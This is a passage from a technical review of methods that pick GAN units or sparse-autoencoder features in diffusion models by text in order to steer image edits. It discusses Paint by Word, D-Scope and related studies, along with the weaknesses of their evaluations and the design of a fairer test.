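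### Painting with words

*Paint by Word* (Bau, Andonian and colleagues, 2021) lets a user mark a region of a generated picture and type what should be there. It then searches for new activations inside that region that make CLIP rate the region as a better match for the text. Because this method doesn't choose units, it accepts any text, whereas the earlier painting program based on *GAN Dissection* needed a set of 20 units for each concept on its menu.

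The program splits the generator's internal representation w into a fixed part w₀ outside the mask m and a part inside that can change:

picture = h(w₀ + w ⊙ m)

Here h is the rest of the generator, and ⊙ m sets everything outside the mask to zero. In BigGAN, w is a set of feature maps, so the split is straightforward. In StyleGAN2, the program uses one set of style values inside the region and another outside. When the researchers asked for a purple bed and hid the rest of the picture from CLIP, but did not split the generator, other parts of the bedroom changed too.

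Raters compared 3,000 edited pictures of beds with the originals, without knowing which was which. The edits used 50 words, and two people judged each pair. The table gives the percentage of edits on which both raters agreed.

| Kind of word | Edited bed fits the word better | Original fits better | Edited picture more realistic | Original more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.8% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 48.8% |
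| Texture | 46.5% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| State | 40.6% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Style | 37.2% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 27.8% |
| Shape | 31.7% | 22.8% | 25.4% | 27.2% |

If both raters had guessed, they would have agreed on each answer 25% of the time. The edits for shape were therefore only slightly better than no edit, even though the program could change everything inside the region. If 20 units chosen by description did no better on shapes, that would be weak evidence against the descriptions. Some edits look less realistic because they don't suit the scene. A gold bed, for example, looks out of place in a cream-coloured room however well the generator draws it.

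Bau and colleagues also found a problem with using CLIP to judge edits. When they used ordinary gradient descent to produce a yellow bird flying through the air, CLIP's score kept improving while the picture looked less and less like a flying bird. They got better pictures by searching for a range of good inputs instead of the single best one. Across 500 descriptions of birds, raters found the pictures from this search more accurate than those from gradient descent 66.2% of the time, and more realistic 75.2% of the time. A method that selects units by CLIP's response could have the same problem, so CLIP shouldn't also be used to judge whether the method worked.

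### What a fair test would need

The BigGAN trained on scenes would be a good generator for a direct test, because people have already described 4,992 of its units. The test would fix a list of concepts in advance and choose the same number of units, perhaps 20, from the same layer in five ways:

- by how well MILAN's descriptions match the concept
- by how well the human descriptions match it
- by IoU with the concept
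- by the causal search that Bau and colleagues used in *GAN Dissection*, which optimises the average causal effect
- at random, from units with similar typical activations

A language model's sentence embeddings could rank the descriptions, with ties broken at random several times. Including the human descriptions matters because better descriptions could succeed even if MILAN's 202 words fail.

Every set of units should be tested the same way. *GAN Dissection* uses a segmentation network's detections of the object to set the forced values k, so using those values would add information that the descriptions don't contain. Setting k to a high percentile of each unit's own activations would avoid this. The test should activate every set at the same positions, including some where the object would make sense, since even well-chosen door units rarely add a door to the sky. It should also report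 insertion and ablation separately and use latent codes that weren't used to choose the units.

The edits should be scored with a model that none of the five methods used, such as a segmentation network that measures how much of the object appeared or disappeared. People could also compare edited and original pictures, as in *Paint by Word*, and say which shows more of the object and which is more realistic. Wu and colleagues' attribute dependency measure could be adapted to check for side effects. They change a target attribute by a fixed amount and record how much the scores for all other attributes move, in standard deviations.

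Different results would point to different problems:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Descriptions do about as well as the causal search | The words are a good guide to what units produce |
| Human descriptions work but MILAN's don't | The captioner is the weak point |
| IoU works but neither kind of description does | The phrases lose information that the activations contain |
| Only the causal search works | When a unit is active is a poor guide to what it produces |
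| Nothing beats random units | 20 units are too few, or the layer is unsuitable |

IoU and the causal search both need concepts that a segmentation network can recognise. A second list should therefore contain phrases that it can't, such as "sea life". For these phrases, the test should compare units chosen by their descriptions only with random units. Free text would be most useful for such phrases, because the older methods don't work on them.

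About 200 comparisons are enough to distinguish a 60% preference for the edited pictures from a 50% one, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding concepts would help more than adding pictures per concept, because all the edits for one concept depend on the same 20 units. With 30 concepts, ten pictures per concept, five sets of units and both interventions, raters would judge 3,000 pairs, as many as in the bedroom study.

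## Does choosing features by text work in diffusion models?

A text search can often find a feature that changes part of a picture in the requested way. The most direct evidence comes from D-Scope, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026. It uses a phrase such as "red dress" to choose one SAE feature in a diffusion model, then forces that feature to be active in the area of the dress. On average, the edited object moved closer to the phrase in SigLIP 2's embedding with every SAE and generator they tried. But D-Scope also uses SigLIP 2 to choose the features and the strength of each edit, so an independent test would probably find smaller gains.

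### Why the question moved to diffusion models

Most of today's best text-to-image generators are diffusion models. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to their stable training, which makes them easier to scale up than GANs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs the same network many times, removing some of the noise each time, guided by the prompt. Each unit produces a new feature map at every step, so a researcher has to choose when to intervene as well as where. Distilled versions such as SDXL Turbo, which Surkov and colleagues study, need only one or a few steps.

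Researchers also moved from single units to SAE features because polysemantic units are hard to use for steering. Turning on a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes could add either to the image. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) compared single units with SAE features in FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion weights. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash described the pictures that most activated each feature, then judged whether individual pictures fitted the description. SAE features generally scored higher than the model's neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally well.

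Some of this literature uses the word "neuron" for something else. The "concept neurons" of Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, are weights, not activations. Given a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat, the method looks for weights θ in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion that satisfy

θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

In *Cones*, the loss L falls as the model gets better at drawing the subject while retaining its ability to draw similar ones. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope ∂L/∂θ is 0.2, their product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.01. Setting all the selected weights to zero makes the model draw the subject. But a weight is the same for every input, so it has no exemplar set to describe, and the method selects weights using photographs of the subject. *Cones* therefore provides little evidence on whether descriptions can be used to find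 controls.

### How D-Scope turns a phrase into an edit

D-Scope works on diffusion transformers, which divide a picture into a grid and keep a list of activations for each position. In the models Xu and colleagues use, each list has 1,152 numbers, and the SAE re-expresses it with 18,432 features.

To prepare, the program generates 10,000 pictures and finds the position in each one where a feature is most active. It keeps the 64 pictures with the highest activations and crops a small patch around each of those positions. The feature's vector is

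v(i) = N(Σ a(i, j) · I(P(i, j)))

Here P(i, j) is patch j of feature i, a(i, j) is the feature's activation on that patch, I gives the patch's SigLIP 2 vector, and N rescales a vector to length 1. SemanticLens builds similar vectors without weighting the patches by activation.

The user then types a phrase q, and D-Scope picks the feature with the highest r · v(i). There are two ways to compute r:

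- Direct retrieval uses the phrase's own vector, r = T(q).
- Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference phrase q₀, such as "dress", so r = N(T(q) − T(q₀)).

Suppose the embedding has only two dimensions, one for dresses and one for redness, with "dress" at (1, 0) and "red dress" at (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), which becomes (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling to unit length. The table gives the scores of three invented features.

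| What the feature's patches show | Vector | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dresses of many colours | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| red objects of many kinds | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| red dresses | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.32 |

If the SAE has no feature for red dresses, direct retrieval picks the general dress feature, which is unlikely to turn a dress red. Contrastive retrieval picks the feature for red objects, even when a red-dress feature exists. This should do no harm, because the edit only affects an area that already contains a dress.

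For the edit itself, a segmentation model outlines the object in the original picture. D-Scope generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise, and changes the activations h at each position p:

h′(p) = h(p) + M(p) · ρ · R · u

M(p) is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, u is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and R is the typical length of the activation vectors at that denoising step. The strength ρ is relative to R, so at ρ = 0.3 the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation vector.

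### How far one feature gets

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, covering two one-step generators, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. For steering, they used the 30 from a middle layer. They also took the SAEs trained on one of the generators, SANA-Sprint, and tried them on SANA, the slower model it imitates.

The test has 100 target concepts, such as a striped shirt or an open umbrella, each in ten contexts. In five contexts the prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other five it asks for a different one, such as a green dress when the target is a red dress. The researchers ran each of the 1,000 cases with three random seeds. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target phrase and a crop around the object.

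Two reference methods use information that D-Scope doesn't have. One rewrites the prompt to describe the edited scene. The other generates a picture from the rewritten prompt, measures how the object's average activations differ from those in the original, and adds that difference in the same way as a decoder direction. The table gives the average gains in thousandths.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
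|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval, average of 15 SAEs | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive retrieval, average of 15 SAEs | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive retrieval, best SAE | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Direction from the target picture | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With the best SAE, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from the target-picture direction on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval with all 15 SAEs on all three generators. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, while changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella, were harder. Shape was also the hardest kind of edit in *Paint by Word*, which doesn't select units, so the choice of features may not be the main obstacle.

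The researchers also used LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, to measure how much the rest of the picture changed. Steering with a single feature changed the surroundings much less than rewriting the prompt did. Contrastive retrieval was not consistently better than direct retrieval on this measure. It reduced the unwanted change with 8 of the 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 of the 15 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it with all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because D-Scope chooses a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what the feature's decoder direction adds to the model.

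### Why the gains are probably too high

In each case, Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths and kept the one with the highest score. Even a useless feature changes the picture somewhat, and the best of ten changes will often raise the score a little by luck. Steering with a randomly chosen feature would show how large this effect is, but the steering results don't include that comparison.

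The target-picture direction was tried at the same ten strengths, so luck would also affect the 86%. If random features gained 10 thousandths on SANA-Sprint, subtracting that from both gains would leave the best SAE with 23.4 of the target-picture direction's 28.8, or 81%. Contrastive retrieval's lead over direct retrieval is more convincing, because both methods had ten attempts and differed only in the feature they chose.

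Picking the strength afterwards is realistic for an artist, who can look at ten versions and keep the best, but less so for a program that has to edit thousands of pictures unsupervised. A poor choice can make the edit worse. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the object.

Another problem is that SigLIP 2 is used for retrieval, for choosing the strength and for scoring. If it scores some other change as redness, the same error can affect all three stages. *Paint by Word* had a similar problem with CLIP. Human raters or a scoring model from another family would be a better check.

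Another experiment in the same study does include a control. For each of ten artistic styles, the researchers found the feature most specific to it and reversed that feature's contribution wherever it was strongly active. With the SAE they selected for each generator, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they used another style's feature. This is good evidence that single features can affect a style, but it doesn't test retrieval by text, because the researchers chose the features by their activations on pictures of each style. The control is also weak, because a feature for mosaics may hardly be active in a watercolour, and reversing it would then change little.

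### Features that text cannot find

D-Scope can only retrieve a feature that is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 pictures. Across the 30 SAEs used for steering, 41.3% of features met this condition, but the number per SAE ranged from 373 to 18,298 out of 18,432.

An SAE that reproduces a layer's activations accurately may still offer few features to search. One SAE for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt reproduced 99.97% of the variation, but only 1.5% of its features were in use. In a sample of 184 features, just one was active in enough pictures.

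On each generator, the three SAEs with the fewest searchable features also gave the weakest edits. Among the other twelve, more searchable features didn't reliably help, and on Nitro-1-PixArt, SAEs with more of them tended to give smaller gains. This may be because a larger selection contains more features whose patches match the phrase but whose directions have a different effect.

### Choosing features by their labels

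D-Scope compares the phrase with pictures, without labeling features. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) choose features by their labels, which is closer to the missing GAN experiment. They run Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 steps and train separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of the process.

Their labels come from pictures generated from 40,000 prompts. Existing models name and outline the objects in these pictures. A feature gets an object's name if its active region and the object have an IoU above 0.5, which is far stricter than the 0.04 threshold in Network Dissection. A feature can have several names.

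To place a dog in the top-left quarter of a picture, the researchers took every feature with "dog" among its names, added their decoder directions at positions in that quarter, and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters. For style, they used the labels and the top pictures to pick three features, one each for cartoons, beach scenes and paintings, and added each one across the whole picture.

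| Stage of the edit | Object in the right quarter | Style edit successful | Change in the picture after a style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

(The text of the paper swaps the 69% and the 78%, which come from its table.)

Guessing would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so placement works well early on and hardly at all later. The layout seems to form very early. The researchers could predict roughly where objects would end up from the labels of the features active in the first step, with an average IoU of about 0.26. By the middle stage, adding "book" features to the top left of one picture turned a tea cup into a book but left the original large book where it was.

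The 80% result shows that features chosen by their labels can influence where an object goes, but not necessarily whether it appears. Tinaz and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "An apple in a basket", for which the model would draw an apple even without the added features. The scoring is also lenient, because a segmentation model rates how well each pixel matches the object's name, and the centre of those ratings always lies in some quarter of the image, even if the object is missing. Adding features with unrelated labels at the same strength would show how much the labels matter.

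The style results are harder to interpret. An edit counts as successful if it raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the label's words even slightly, and an edit with no effect on style might do that half the time. The researchers also picked the three features at the middle stage, then used the features with the most similar labels at the other two stages, which may partly explain why the middle stage did best.

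### Prompts that block a feature

A feature can also work with one prompt and fail with another. Shabalin and colleagues found a feature in FLUX.1 that was most active on anime-style pictures. Adding it changed the style for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". They suggest that features in later layers do little unless they relate to what earlier layers have produced. The church generator's door units had a similar limit, as they rarely produced doors in the sky.

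So a label such as "anime style" is an incomplete guide to steering, even if it describes the top pictures perfectly. D-Scope's gains are averages, so some of its features could likewise work in only some of the ten contexts. Shabalin and colleagues added features during the first five of seven steps, because adding them at every step caused visible faults. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details. They present these results as examples and don't measure how often steering succeeds.

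Surkov and colleagues choose features for editing without needing a good label. According to Xu and colleagues, the Surkov program generates both the original picture and the desired one, then compares which SAE features are active in each. This is useful for studying the model, but someone who already has the desired picture has less need to steer towards it.

### Writing the label from the effect

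Another option is to switch a feature on first and name it afterwards. Olson and colleagues did this with an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors. They kept the features that respond to nouns, adjectives or adverbs in captions, about 10% of the total. For each feature, they generated pictures with and without it and asked a vision-language model for keywords that distinguished the two sets. The labels include "elderly", "neon" and "blonde hair".

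They then used CLIP to check the labels on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes. Steered pictures had an average similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the label added. This difference of 0.012 is statistically significant, but steering lowered the similarity to the original prompt by four times as much, from 0.264 for unsteered pictures to 0.216. Some loss is unavoidable when a picture gains something that wasn't in the prompt, but one this large suggests that steering also damaged what the user had asked for.

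The approach may not carry over easily to newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, and Olson and colleagues found it much harder to steer.

### Features that detect and features that produce

D-Scope and the labels of Tinaz and colleagues both rely on what activates a feature, which may be a poor guide to what the feature produces, as with GAN units. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured these two properties separately for SAE features in two language models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

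They begin by listing the 20 words (or pieces of words) that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. Each feature then gets two scores:

- The input score is the share of the words that most activate the feature which are also on its list.
- The output score measures how likely a word on the list becomes when the researchers force the feature on after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

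The output score is the rise in

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list. If that word ranks first or second and has a probability of 0.8, the value is almost exactly 0.8.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Activating it weakly had no effect, and activating it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and activating it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

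Arad and colleagues then tested steering on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly. They report that leaving out features with low output scores improved results two to three times, but this compares their scores with those published by the benchmark's developers. In their own tests, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times as high). The rest of the reported improvement must come from other differences between the two set-ups.

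These figures may not apply to image generators, which don't output a list of words. But the same kind of mismatch occurs in them, as with the diagonal-stroke feature in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*.

Rankings can also miss good features when several are combined. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features doesn't steadily improve steering. The researchers kept the top half of a selected set and replaced the other half with features drawn at random from the ranks around the cut-off. Some of the new sets worked better than the original.

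A practical remedy would be to use text only to shortlist features. For "red dress", a program could retrieve ten features, generate five pictures with each one forced on, and keep the feature whose pictures a separate model or a person judges best. That takes 50 pictures per phrase, while testing every feature of one of D-Scope's SAEs the same way would take 92,160.
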